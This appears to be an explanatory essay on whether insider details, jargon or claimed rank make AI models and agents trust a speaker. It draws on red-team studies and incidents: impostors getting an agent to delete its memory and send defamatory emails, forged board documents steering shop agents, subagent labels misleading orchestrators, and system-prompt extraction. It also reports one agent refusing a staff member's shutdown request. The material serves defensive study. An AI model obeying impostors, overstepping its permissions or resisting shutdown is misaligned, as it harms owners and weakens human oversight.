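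Models form impressions of their users. *What Kind of User Are You?*, by Chen, Wu and colleagues, identifies directions in the hidden states of several open chatbots that correspond to guesses about the user, which the paper calls a "User Model". *TalkTuner*, a tool from related research, lets experimenters push those guesses up or down. The LessWrong post *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you're educated* applies the method to Llama-2-13b, an old open model. On 1,000 school arithmetic problems, the user disputed the model's correct answer without giving a reason. The author then repeated the test with the model wrong and the user right.

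| Model's impression of the user | Accepted a wrong correction | Accepted a right correction |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 62% | 86% |
| Pushed toward "educated" | 97% | 99.5% |
| Pushed toward "uneducated" | 39% | 64% |

An equally large push in a random direction changed almost nothing. A commenter objected that deferring to people who know more is sensible, and the last column partly supports this. But the model became worse at telling right corrections from wrong ones. Without the push, it accepted right corrections 24 points more often than wrong ones. When it took the user to be educated, the difference shrank to 2.5 points. So an impression of the user can change a model's behavior even when the user claims no rank. However, the author created this impression artificially, and the experiment does not show that jargon would create it or that it would give the user access to anything.

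As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have varied insider details while keeping style and claims fixed. It is therefore unknown whether internal names, developer jargon or quoted instructions lead a model, on their own, to treat a speaker as more authoritative. Several experiments come close, but each leaves out a different part of the question.

*Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (Abbas and Xu, 2026) comes closest to answering this question. A user claimed to have helped develop each of five assistants, and all five replied that they could not verify this. The user then asked each assistant to write a test that would distinguish a real developer from anyone else. Claude refused because it had no way to check the answers. ChatGPT wrote questions but insisted that good answers would show knowledge, not identity. Qwen, Mistral and Llama wrote questions, read the answers and accepted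 the user as a developer.

The researchers had prepared the answers from public documentation and general engineering knowledge. Some of Mistral's questions were about undisclosed training data and private performance measures, and it had no record to check the replies against. Technical detail that sounded right persuaded these models, so an invented detail might work as well as a genuine one, at least when the model has nothing to compare it with.

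Even having a record to check against may not help models much. *KC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for agents, includes a simulated shop where the agent should notice if a customer's credentials do not match the shop's records. Agents overlooked mismatches at about the same rate whether the false email address resembled the customer's name or plainly belonged to someone else.

Abbas and Xu report that the models granted no new privileges after accepting the user as a developer. For Qwen and Mistral, that conclusion rests on the models' own answers when the user asked whether developer status had changed anything. The user did ask Llama for server names, keys and other secrets, and it refused. A larger limitation is that the user always claimed to be a developer before giving any technical answers, so the experiment cannot show what the same technical knowledge would have achieved without the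 claim. The paper also reports only one staged conversation per model, so it cannot show how often the models respond this way.

*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) varies knowledge more systematically. In this benchmark, an impostor tries to get money or passwords out of a personal agent. At the first of four levels, the impostor knows almost nothing about the agent's owner. At the second, the impostor knows names and family relationships, and at the third and fourth, medical records and past payments. The impostor's success rate rose sharply at the third level, but at that level the agent also loses its means of checking the story, and the impostor's plan grows from at most three steps to between five and eight. He, Han and colleagues attribute the rise to the loss of verification, which is plausible, but their design cannot separate that effect from the effect of richer knowledge.

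There is even less evidence on phrasing borrowed from a system prompt. Ye and colleagues tested this in only one small model. When they moved a genuine system prompt away from the start of the conversation, it hardly registered as system text, so its wording alone was not enough.

### When insider language counts against the speaker

Specialist language can also make a model more guarded. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, analyzed 2,390 requests that students sent to three models from 2024 during a cyber defense competition. All of the students were defending computer systems with permission. The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload," and 11.2% of the rest. They also refused more often when a student mentioned being authorized (21.8%, against 11.6% otherwise). They refused 50% of requests with both features.

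Students may have mentioned their authorization mainly when making sensitive requests, so the raw comparison proves little. The researchers therefore rewrote refused requests without the mention, and the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that drop might have occurred anyway, because a model that refuses a request once may not refuse it again. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate claims of permission with attempts to trick them. The models tested are now old, but the proposed mechanism would apply to any cue that impostors commonly use.

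Insider details may also make a model suspect that the conversation is a test. Employees who know a system's internal names, like the Larkspur engineer, have better channels than the public chat window, and many of those who do write to a model as ordinary users are testing it. Researchers also build test scenarios around confidential names, special access and tempting requests. A model that has read about such tests could reasonably take an unexplained internal name as a sign of one.

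One conversation shows how a model might make this inference. A user of Claude Code asked Claude Opus 4.7 how likely it was that their exchange was an evaluation, and told it to split its reasoning into priors and likelihoods. The model answered 30% to 40%. It counted the question itself as the strongest evidence of a test, and added that the request's statistical vocabulary was typical of researchers, not of someone fixing a program. The user then asked how its estimate would change in other circumstances.

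| Circumstance | Model's estimate that it was in a test |
|---|---|
| The conversation as it was | 35% |
| The user's address belongs to Anthropic | 65% |
| No memory files from earlier work | 55% |
| Twenty turns of ordinary debugging came first | 10% |

The model wrote that an Anthropic employee who asked such a question would probably be running an evaluation. It treated the memory files as evidence of a real user because a detailed history would take a lot of work to fake, and twenty turns of debugging would take even more. So although an Anthropic address might gain a user some trust, it also made the model more likely to conclude that nothing in the conversation was real.

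One model gave these numbers about itself after the user demanded exact figures. It raised its estimate for the actual conversation from 35% to 45% when the user argued further about how often such questions occur in tests. The answer also does not show that the model makes this calculation when nobody asks. In Zhong's comparison, the user's identity changed the same model's behavior, but under 2% of its reasoning traces mentioned the user or a possible test. The frequent mentions of evaluation after a stated job in AI safety are better evidence that insider status can suggest a test.

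It is hard to predict how a model would act on the suspicion. It might refuse a request it would otherwise have granted, because a test is probably designed to catch mistakes, or it might grant the request because a simulated document can't harm anyone. The Claude model in the exchange wrote that its uncertainty was a reason to behave the same way in either case, but a stated intention is weak evidence of how a model will act.

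### An experiment that would separate the cues

The Larkspur case could be adapted into a direct test. The system prompt would describe a fictional internet provider, list several project names, and state which the provider has announced and which are internal. It would reserve certain documents for the provider's developers, without saying how to recognize a developer. Researchers would then vary four features of the request independently.

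| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Insider detail | None; an announced project name; an unpublished one; an invented one |
| Claim of rank | None; the speaker says they are one of the developers |
| Phrasing | A customer's; an engineer's; the clipped rules of a system prompt |
| Channel | User message; developer message |

This gives 48 combinations (4 × 2 × 3 × 2). The names should rotate between runs so that "Larkspur" is sometimes the announced project, sometimes the unpublished one and sometimes absent from the list. Otherwise, a difference in the model's behavior might come from the name itself. Each restricted document would contain a random code, and a program could check whether the code appeared in the reply. The same users should also request documents that are open to everyone, because the model might become more helpful in general without taking the user for staff.

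For any fixed claim, phrasing and channel, let p(d) be the share of conversations in which the model releases a restricted document after detail d. Three differences then matter:

effect of knowing = p(unpublished) − p(none)

effect of secrecy = p(unpublished) − p(public)

effect of being right = p(unpublished) − p(invented)

*Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) makes this kind of comparison. Its experiments give a monitoring model the same action and the same statement that someone has authorized the action, and vary only the note on whether anybody verified the statement. The effect of the statement is the approval rate with it minus the approval rate without it. The same subtraction would measure the effect of a project name.

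The competing explanations predict different results in the user channel.

| Explanation | What the experiment should find |
|---|---|
| The model goes by the channel | No detail, claim or phrasing changes the release rate |
| Knowledge works as a credential | Unpublished names raise it, even in a customer's words and without a claim; public and invented names do little |
| Sounding like an insider is enough | Invented names work about as well as unpublished ones |
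| Style does the work | An engineer's phrasing raises it, and names add nothing once the phrasing is fixed |
| Details support a claim | Names raise it only when the speaker also claims to be a developer |
| Details arouse suspicion | Names lower it, most of all alongside a claim and technical phrasing |

More than one of these could be true of the same model. Requests in the developer channel provide a check, because they have the authority to release the document and should succeed whatever name they contain. If they often fail, the model is refusing for some other reason, and its refusals in the user channel are weak evidence about how it responds to identity.

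The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose the model releases documents in 10% of conversations without a name and 15% of those with one. Detecting that difference with the usual error rates (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real effect) takes about 700 conversations for each kind of detail. Each kind of detail occurs in six combinations of claim and phrasing within the user channel, so about 115 conversations per combination would be enough. Detecting an effect as small as Zhong's averages would take several times as many. The rule would also have to be loose enough that the model sometimes releases a document, so the results would be little evidence about rules that a model never breaks.

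Models seldom mention that they suspect a test, so the researchers would need to measure suspicion separately. After each reply, they could copy the conversation and ask the model in the copy how likely it was that the exchange was an evaluation, which would leave the original reply untouched. They could also run every combination twice, once at the start of a conversation and once after twenty turns of ordinary customer service. If an unpublished name lowers the release rate in the short version and raises it in the long one, suspicion of a test is the likely reason for the difference.

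## What happens when someone impersonates an agent's owner?

A chat assistant that mistakes a stranger for staff can hand over a document. An agent with its own files, email account and long-term memory can also delete data, write to other people on its owner's behalf and change the instructions it will follow later. The owner sets up the agent and controls its permissions, so someone who passes as the owner can get the agent to do all of these things.

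Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave twenty AI researchers two weeks with six such agents and encouraged them to make the agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, each on its own virtual machine, where they could run commands and install programs. They had email accounts and talked to their owners, other researchers and sometimes each other on Discord, a messaging platform. Two of them, Doug and Mira, used Claude Opus 4.6, and the other four used the open model Kimi K2.5.

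An OpenClaw agent learns who its owner is from text files. The software inserts these files into the model's context at every turn, and the agent can edit them. Shapira and colleagues point out that the files name an owner but don't tie the name to anything the model can verify.

### The same false name in two channels

A researcher who did not own Ash, one of the Kimi agents, repeatedly asked it for sensitive information about other users. Ash treated the requests as suspicious, refused to deal with that user any further and referred such matters to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. A Discord account keeps the same ID number when its display name changes. Ash noticed that the researcher's ID had not changed and refused.

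The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name, where Ash had no access to the earlier conversation or its own warnings about this user. Ash inferred ownership mainly from the display name and the tone of the messages, without checking further. It began preparing to shut down its system. It also followed the researcher's instructions to delete the files that held its memory, tool settings, persona and records of the people it had dealt with. The researcher then gave the agent a new name and reassigned administrative access to it.

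The researcher's account had the same ID number in both channels, but Ash could compare it with the number on earlier messages only in the first. The second channel was empty, and Ash couldn't tell whose number it was because its instructions apparently contained only the owner's name. Shapira and colleagues suggest adding the owner's number to those instructions. Even in the first channel, Ash detected a change of name but did not establish who was speaking. An impostor who had joined with a new account already called "Chris" might have passed there too, unless the real Chris had recently written in the channel.

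The private channel therefore lacked an earlier message to compare the number with, the record of suspicion, and any routine check on someone who asks for a privileged action. All three were missing at once, so the case cannot show which would have been enough to stop the impostor. OpenAI's rule that only the original user or developer may widen an agent's scope would not have helped, because Ash believed it was talking to that person.

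After the two weeks ended, a researcher used the same method to report an emergency. Posing as Chris, the researcher told Ash that a certain man was trying to harm Chris and all Jews, and asked it to warn as many people as possible. Ash emailed its contacts, and within minutes colleagues were sending the researcher worried questions. Ash also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but its account was already suspended. Chris could not have recalled the defamatory emails, although a backup could have restored deleted files.

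### Strangers who did not claim to be the owner

Impersonation was often unnecessary. Doug and Mira listed, created and transferred files for a researcher who was not their owner, often when the request had no clear purpose and did not benefit the owner. Another researcher told Ash that a request was urgent and specified the exact format for a list of emails. Ash provided a list of 124, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and then the full text of nine.

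In one case, the person making the request used an insider detail, the owner's name. The team set up an agent called Jarvis for a fictional owner, Danny, and planted private information in his mailbox. A researcher introduced himself to Jarvis, mentioned Danny and described a project with a deadline. Jarvis refused a direct request for the social security number in an email, but when the researcher asked for the emails, it sent them with the social security and bank account numbers included. The name may have made the story more convincing. But Doug and Mira obeyed a stranger who gave no such story, so Jarvis might have complied without one too.

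Another researcher gained lasting control over Ash by proposing that they write a constitution for the Discord server together. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, and the researcher could still edit the page. The researcher later added a list of banned members, and Ash removed them from the server. The researcher also added a "holiday" on which Ash was to get other agents to shut down, and Ash tried. Ash also sent the link to another agent without being asked. The researcher no longer needed to persuade Ash in conversation, because Ash got the new rules from a document it already treated as its own.

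Ash still deferred heavily to its owner, Chris. Ash had published the names of six researchers without their consent, and one of them used this to demand larger and larger concessions. Ash spent more than an hour promising to leave the server. When Chris said that the server belonged to Ash, and that Ash could remove anyone who wanted it gone, Ash immediately agreed to stay. An agent should accept that kind of correction from its real owner, but Ash would presumably have accepted the same message from the person impersonating Chris in the private channel.

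### Attempts that failed

The agents also refused many requests. One researcher sent an agent more than fourteen variations of fake configuration commands and tags meant to confer administrator rights, and it treated them all as ordinary text. Another asked an agent to forge the sender's address on an email, and it refused even after the researcher said several times that the exercise was harmless. Jarvis, which had given away Danny's emails, refused to alter the stored copies for the same researcher.

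In one failed attempt, a researcher emailed Doug and Mira from his own address, claimed to be their owner, Andy, and said that a thief had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts. Both agents rejected the story. The researcher then offered a photograph and answers to personal questions as proof. Doug refused these too, saying "you're offering authentication methods you control." The Larkspur message also relies on proof that its sender controls.

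However, Doug and Mira settled the matter by asking Andy's Discord account whether it was still Andy and accepting the answer as proof. A thief in control of the account would have given the same answer. Each agent then took the other's agreement as further confirmation, although both had relied on the same account. They were right because the story was false, but if it had been true, they would have kept obeying the thief and ignored their owner.

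Ash may have acted differently from Doug and Mira because Ash ran on Kimi and they ran on Claude, but their situations also differed. The impostor asked Doug and Mira to abandon an established contact on Discord, while Ash was in an empty channel and had no established contact. All three agents stayed with the first sign of identity available to them, and only Ash ended up with the wrong person.

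Shapira and colleagues say they did not set out to estimate failure rates. Several researchers tried to impersonate an owner and failed before one succeeded, and the team did not record every failed attempt. The study therefore shows that the attack can work, but we can't use it to estimate how often or to rank the two models. Even if a new channel worked only 5% of the time, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of twenty independent attempts would succeed (1 − 0.95²⁰).

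### A shopkeeper and a forged board decision

An impostor can also invoke an institution that outranks the agent. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, called Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers on Slack. It refused orders for sensitive items and requests for harmful instructions, but employees talked it into many discount codes and some free goods, including a tungsten cube, mostly without claiming any authority.

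Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which newer Claude models ran the shop with better records and web access. Claudius now had to research costs and delivery times before quoting a price. A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved. But Seymour approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, and tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic thinks the procedures and research tools helped more than the chief executive did.

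These changes were meant to improve the business, and Anthropic added no new defenses against manipulation. During a vote on the chief executive's name, one employee claimed that an entire part of the organization had voted for a particular option, and Claudius accepted this without evidence. Someone then suggested putting a colleague's name into the title, and Claudius announced that the colleague had been elected as the actual chief executive. The people running the project had to give the position back to Seymour.

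Anthropic then lent both versions of the shop to the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, Claudius started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 on a single purchase. Futurism reports that one staff member convinced Claudius that charging for goods violated the newspaper's policy. Prices soon fell to zero. Claudius also bought and gave away a PlayStation, wine and a live fish. The business ended more than $1,000 in debt, so the limit on each purchase evidently did not cap total spending.

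Seymour ended the free promotion when it was in charge. A reporter then produced forged documents in which a board suspended Seymour's powers and halted all sales for profit. Seymour and Claudius both accepted them as genuine. Seymour was supposed to check Claudius's decisions, but Anthropic notes that the two ran on the same underlying model and shared many of the same blind spots. Neither had an independent record of the board's decisions, so having Seymour read the same forgery added little protection.

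Vendo, a later agent from Andon Labs, did better and rejected a forged letter. Lichtenberg reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) that about 25 journalists at *Fortune* tested Vendo while it was buying supplies for a conference. One editor had Claude write a fake letter on hotel letterhead that named senior *Fortune* staff and told Vendo to treat a request as officially approved.

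This was only one refusal, and Lichtenberg does not say which goods the letter was meant to obtain. Vendo had already refused to buy firearms, marijuana and edible insects, so it may have objected to the goods rather than the letter. It also refused when a staff member asked it to shut itself down and hand control back to a human, which was a failure if that person had the right to give the order. A more suspicious agent will reject more impostors, but unless it has a way to recognize its owner, it will also reject more genuine instructions.

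### Agents that trust other agents' labels

Many systems now use one agent, the orchestrator, to assign parts of a task to other agents, called subagents, and to decide which subagents' results to use. The orchestrator usually identifies subagents only by the labels its software displays. An attacker may be able to change these labels, much as the researcher changed a display name on Discord.

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these labels matter, using a design that allows estimates of how often things go wrong. In each task, an orchestrator could use four subagents, one with secret harmful instructions and three that served the user. The labels showed a subagent's model, its tier (top-level or cheaper), or whether it came from the same model family as the orchestrator. They could be true, false or hidden. The orchestrator could not change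 files itself, so the subagent it trusted with the work gained the power to change them.

The team combined 30 scenarios with seven ways of labeling the subagents, three kinds of harmful goal and three rules about how many subagents the orchestrator had to consult, which made 1,890 tasks. They ran these on 16 systems built from eight models and three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools and subagents). The models were two each from the GPT, Kimi, GLM and Minimax families, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3. Of 30,240 attempted runs, 27,826 were valid.

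In one run, a user asked for more disk space on a computer whose cleaning program deleted far too much. The false labels presented an outside model as a member of the orchestrator's family. The orchestrator had that model run the program, while the real family member only inspected it. Another subagent checked the work after the deletion, and the task still ended as a success.

False family labels had a large effect on whose answer the orchestrator received and a smaller effect on who acted. The figures below are averages over the eight models in one harness, OpenCode.

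| What happened | True family labels | False family labels |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator obtained the harmful subagent's response | 25.9% | 74.6% |
| The harmful subagent was given part of the work | 62.3% | 77.7% |
| Its response determined what was carried out | 18.1% | 25.3% |

False model names also raised the harmful subagent's share of assignments from 64.2% to 79.1%. Mao and colleagues attribute such shifts to the labels alone. But in the paired examples they print, the set of models behind the labels also changes, which could explain some of the difference.

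When another subagent's evidence contradicted the harmful advice, the orchestrator still followed that advice or let the harmful subagent act in 72.0% of cases on average, with a range of 48.0% to 100% across the 16 systems. These cases are a small part of the benchmark, as Mao and colleagues list only 760 runs in which a subagent kept its authority after a contradiction. Their small number helps explain why Kimi-K2.6, which never overruled the harmful subagent in such cases, still had one of the lowest scores for final harm.

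Consulting more subagents helped only partly. When the orchestrator had to consult all four and one of them recommended something dangerous, a safer answer was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in 25.0%. When the orchestrator had consulted all four and had contrary evidence, the harm spread in 13.4% of tasks if it changed course before the first action, compared with 56.5% if it changed course afterward.

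These estimates come from constructed tasks, and another language model judged the results. The judge agreed fairly well with experts on the 96 runs they also rated (0.72 for final harm, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The benchmark measures trust between agents, so its percentages do not measure how often an agent would obey a false owner. Laboratory studies of deference, such as Wang's audit experiment, also produced rates, but the model in those studies had no reason to doubt the sender.

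The team also tried three defenses on one model, Minimax-M3. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measurements across the three harnesses, although the score for final harm got slightly worse in two harnesses. Requiring a check before any action improved most measures in two harnesses but made six of eight worse in the third, OpenClaw, probably because subagents' safer answers seldom reached the orchestrator and the check had little information to use.

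The third defense kept the labels and added proof that they were genuine. Final harm rose in all three harnesses, from 17.6 to 24.1 in OpenCode and by less in the others. This proof stops an outsider from posing as a trusted model, but here the harmful subagent could have an accurate label. The orchestrator treated proof of the subagent's identity as a reason to trust its advice.

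## Why does knowledge stop proving identity once it is cheap to gather?

The researcher who took over Ash needed only the owner's display name and an empty channel. A more careful agent might also expect its owner to know things that strangers don't, such as the current project's name or which files changed last week. But the more outsiders know these details, the less the agent should trust someone for knowing them, and more outsiders can learn them without the owner noticing.

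### The value of a known fact

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use here in terms of odds. Odds of 1 to 4 that a speaker is an insider mean a probability of 20%. The rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × P(knows | insider) / P(knows | outsider)

The prior odds are the odds that the speaker is an insider before they show any knowledge, and the posterior odds are the odds afterward. P(knows | insider) is the share of insiders who know the fact, and P(knows | outsider) is the share of outsiders who do. The likelihood ratio is the first share divided by the second. If the ratio is 1, knowing the fact is no evidence of who is speaking, even if it sounds like something only staff would know.

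Suppose one speaker in 1,000 is an insider, so the prior odds are 1 to 999, and 90% of insiders know a certain fact.

| Outsiders who know the fact | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a speaker who knows it is an insider |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 1,000 | 50% |
| 0.9% | 100 | 9% |
| 9% | 10 | 1% |

In every row, 900 of the million speakers are insiders who know the fact. The number of outsiders who know it rises from about 900 in the first row to about 90,000 in the last. Even then, 91% of outsiders have never heard of it, so the company's employees could honestly say that few people outside know it.

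The prior odds that a speaker is an insider matter just as much. On an internal phone line where half the callers are staff, a fact that 9% of outsiders know raises the chance that the caller is an insider from 50% to 91%. In a public chat window with one insider per 1,000 speakers, the same fact raises it from 0.1% to 1%. Trusting people because they know such a fact can therefore work well enough at a staff help desk but fail badly in a public assistant.

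### Impostors look it up first

The figure for outsiders is an average, mostly over people who have no reason to learn the fact. Few customers of an internet provider have ever wondered what its support project is called, but someone who plans to pose as an employee will find out before starting the conversation.

Let u be the share of outsiders who are impostors, s the chance that an impostor manages to find the fact, and g the share of other outsiders who happen to know it. Then

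P(knows | outsider) = (1 − u) × g + u × s

In the first row of the table, g is 0.09%. If one outsider in 200 is an impostor and 90% of impostors find the fact, the share of outsiders who know it rises to 0.54%. The chance that a speaker who knows the fact is an insider then falls from 50% to 14%. A company that surveyed its customers would still get a figure close to 0.09%, because impostors are few and would be unlikely to admit what they know.

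The effect is stronger among people who ask for something restricted. Ordinary customers don't request a staff discount table, so nearly everyone who does is either staff or an impostor. In that group, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / s, where 0.9 is the share of employees who know the project name and s is the share of impostors who do. If s is also 0.9, the ratio is 1, and mentioning the name is no evidence of identity. If s is higher, the ratio drops below 1, and a correct name makes it slightly more likely that the speaker is an impostor.

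An impostor has reason to search when the search costs less than the expected gain:

C < p × G

Here C is the effort the search takes, p is the chance that knowing the fact gets the impostor in, and G is the value of what is inside. The risk of punishment adds to C. The name of a customer's first school opens only that customer's account, so an attacker must repeat the search for each victim. The name Larkspur is the same in every conversation, so the effort per attempt falls to C / n when someone uses it n times or shares it with n others.

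### From the bank counter to the password reset

Banks have used personal questions to identify customers for more than a century. In a 1906 speech to fellow bankers, William M. Hayden of Baltimore described the cards his bank's new customers filled in with their birthplace, occupation, age and mother's maiden name. He called the maiden name a "strong test of identity" because people outside the family rarely knew it. He also said that outsiders seldom tried to withdraw money from a customer's account.

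Under those conditions, the question was probably a good test. Learning a stranger's maiden name took time, and an impostor had to appear at the counter and could get into only one account if he succeeded. In the 2000s, websites adopted similar questions so people could reset forgotten passwords without calling a help desk. This saved the companies money but let anyone with an internet connection try the questions on any account.

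The best-known failure came in 2008, when an intruder got into the Yahoo email account of Sarah Palin, then the Republican candidate for US vice president. The security questions included her date of birth and where she met her spouse. The student accused of the break-in said finding the answers online took less than an hour, according to CIO, a technology magazine. Palin was unusual in having so much of her life on the public record, but her account was also obviously worth an hour's work to an intruder.

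### What acquaintances and strangers could guess

In *It's no secret*, Schechter, Brush and Egelman (2009) tested the password-reset questions that AOL, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo then used. Participants answered the questions, and people who knew them tried to guess the answers. Acquaintances whom the participants would not have trusted with their email password guessed 17% of the answers. According to Memex 1.1's blog post on the study, *Are Your "Secret Questions" Too Easily Answered?*, the study involved 130 people, and trusted acquaintances had a 28% success rate.

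Participants forgot 20% of their own answers within six months, so the owner is about 4.7 times as likely to give the right answer as a distrusted acquaintance (80% / 17%). This likelihood ratio was 1,000 for the fact in the first row of the table above.

An attacker didn't always need to know the victim to answer their security questions. Schechter and colleagues could guess 13% of the answers within five attempts by trying those most popular among the other participants. They caution that the participants came from the same area, which made their answers more alike than those of the general public.

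The main weakness of these questions is that many people share the same answers. An attacker can try the most common answers first, so guessing is easier than the number of possible answers suggests. Schneier on Security's *Secret Questions* (2010) excerpts a study of how common human names are. An attacker with three guesses per question, a typical limit before a site locks the account, would get into about one account in 84. Apart from full names, no kind of name in the study gave more than 8 bits of effective security against such an attacker.

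*Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* (Bonneau, Caron and colleagues, 2015) had far more data because it studied questions in use at Google. It analyzed hundreds of millions of answers and about 11 million account recovery attempts from 2013. Two of the researchers summarized the results for the public.

| Question | Users | Guesses allowed | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorite food | English-speaking | 1 | 19.7% |
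| Father's middle name | Spanish-speaking | 10 | 21% |
| First teacher's name | Arabic-speaking | 10 | 24% |
| City of birth | Korean-speaking | 10 | 39% |

Bursztein and Caron (2015) report in *New Research* that the favorite food was pizza. An answer that an attacker guesses correctly 19.7% of the time on the first try gives about 2.3 bits of protection against that try (log₂(1 / 0.197)).

These figures assume the attacker knows which answers are popular. Google had its own records, but an outsider can get almost the same information. The researchers paid $100 to ask 1,000 people for their favorite food and their father's middle name, and had the replies in less than a day. The Morning Paper's *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* (2016), a computer scientist's summary of the study, calls the resulting list very effective for guessing. In the attacker's condition, C was $100 for the whole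 English-speaking population, a tiny amount per account.

Even questions that should have a unique answer for each person can be vulnerable to this kind of guessing. A single guess at an English-speaking user's frequent flyer number would have succeeded 4.2% of the time, because many people had made up an answer and chosen the same one. Of the users who admitted in a survey to giving false answers, 37% had hoped to make their answers harder to guess, but as a group they made them easier to guess.

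Account owners also struggled to answer the more secure questions. Only 9% could recall their frequent flyer number and 22% their library card number, compared with 76% for their father's middle name. Among English-speaking users in the United States, 40% failed to recall their answer, while codes sent by text message worked more than 80% of the time. Bonneau and colleagues concluded that it was nearly impossible to find questions that were both secure and memorable, and recommended never relying on security questions alone.

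Google's study measured guessing by an attacker who knows nothing about a particular victim. Someone who looked up the victim's birthplace or parents would guess correctly more often, as the Palin case suggests. The study's percentages are therefore closer to a lower limit on the danger than an estimate of it.

### The tax agency's transcripts

A breach of the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in 2014 and 2015 provides a count of real impostors and a rough estimate for real owners, both of which laboratory studies lack. In January 2014 the IRS opened Get Transcript, a website where people could view and download their tax records. It supplied 23 million transcripts in the six and a half months before mid-April 2015. To get in, a user had to enter a code sent to an email address, give five pieces of personal information, and answer "out of wallet" questions, so called because a stolen wallet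 would not contain the answers.

The IRS took the site down on May 21, 2015, after staff noticed that many confirmation emails had bounced. Its watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), later published figures on the first group of suspicious attempts the agency had traced.

| Stage | Attempts that reached it | Attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Five pieces of personal information | 224,688 | 151,943 (68%) |
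| Out-of-wallet questions | 151,943 | 124,870 (82%) |

TIGTA's *The Internal Revenue Service Did Not Identify and Assist All Individuals* (2016) shows that 56% of these attempts succeeded. The agency's investigators kept finding more victims. By early 2016 they thought that intruders might have opened 724,000 accounts and had failed to open another 576,000, according to *IG* (2016), a report in the government technology trade publication FCW. Those figures also give a success rate of 56%.

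The rightful owners did only somewhat better than impostors. TIGTA's *Improvements Are Needed to Strengthen Electronic Authentication Process Controls* (2016) reports an IRS estimate that about 22% of legitimate taxpayers failed the check, so about 78% passed. The likelihood ratio for passing was therefore about 1.4 (78% / 56%). If nine in ten visitors were genuine, a visitor who passed the whole check had about a 93% chance of being genuine, up only slightly from 90% before the check.

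Both rates are rough, because some attempts failed due to system errors, the 22% was the agency's own estimate, and the IRS cautioned that some of the suspicious visits might prove legitimate, for example because a family shared an email address. But even a true ratio of 3 or 4 would be far too low to protect a tax record.

The impostors did so well because they used personal information stolen from other companies, and FCW adds that they could find many of the remaining answers with ordinary online search tools. The IRS had rated the risk of false identities on the site as low. That rating might have been reasonable if the people who try to get into such a site were average strangers rather than impostors who prepare.

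An attacker could have spent $300 researching each person and still made a profit. The IRS linked about 252,400 potentially fraudulent tax returns to the incident. It stopped most of them but paid $490 million in refunds on 63,000. That is about $377 for each of the 1.3 million targeted accounts, including those where the attack failed.

In testimony reported by The Tax Adviser, a journal for accountants, the inspector general blamed the weakening of such checks on repeated data breaches, the amount of information freely available online and the growth of online commerce. All three were changes outside the questions themselves, so the same question about an old loan could have been a fair test in 1995 and a poor one in 2015.

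### What the rules now allow

NIST's current guidelines, published in July 2025, bar security questions as a way to log in. They also forbid organizations from using knowledge-based checks to verify an applicant's identity before opening an account. The applicant must instead show control of something, such as a phone number or a bank account, or match a face or fingerprint on record.

NIST still permits knowledge questions as part of a program to detect fraud. This is sensible, since a wrong answer can prompt a closer look even when a right answer proves little. In the IRS figures, though, about 44% of the impostors' attempts failed, as did 22% of legitimate users, so a failure only doubled the odds that the visitor was an impostor.

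Another NIST rule requires organizations to prevent unsuccessful applicants from working out which of their details matched the official record, because thieves use such feedback to correct stolen data. A conversational assistant can easily give this kind of feedback. If it treats "Larkspur" as familiar and an invented name as a mistake, anyone with a list of flower names can find the right one by trying each.

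### Instructions that outsiders can read

The Larkspur user quoted two sentences of the assistant's instructions. This seems harder to fake than knowing a project name, but the instructions for several widely used systems are public or nearly so. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared such instructions with what the systems disclosed.

| System | How outsiders can read its instructions |
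|---|---|
| Grok, xAI's chatbot | xAI published them |
| Gemini CLI and Codex CLI, coding agents from Google and OpenAI | They are part of the open-source code |
| Claude Code | Outsiders have read them from the software package that users install |

Developers publish other internal-sounding details too. OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes roles and their levels of authority, and the makers of open models publish the special tokens that separate one speaker's turn from the next. A user who discusses developer messages and special tokens has shown only that they have read documentation. Publication lets customers see what rules a model follows, but it also means that knowing the published text is not evidence that someone works for the developer.

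Zheng and colleagues measured how much of a model's unpublished instructions an outsider could recover through ordinary conversation. They reported success on all 41 commercial models they tried in January 2026. They counted a model as a success if it described its instructions in much the same way each time, which doesn't show that the description was correct. They recovered the actual wording from one model, Grok (2% of the sample). They obtained a detailed account with specific rules from 29% of models, and from 68% only the model's basic identity and general principles, such as being helpful and avoiding harm.

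A consistent answer can also be wrong. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never named the right one. So the claim of complete success is weak evidence of how many real instructions leaked.

Tests with known instructions are more informative. The team gave four leading models its own instructions and scored how closely the recovered text matched the originals in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match.

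| Model | No protection | Told not to reveal the instructions | Also told how such attempts work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

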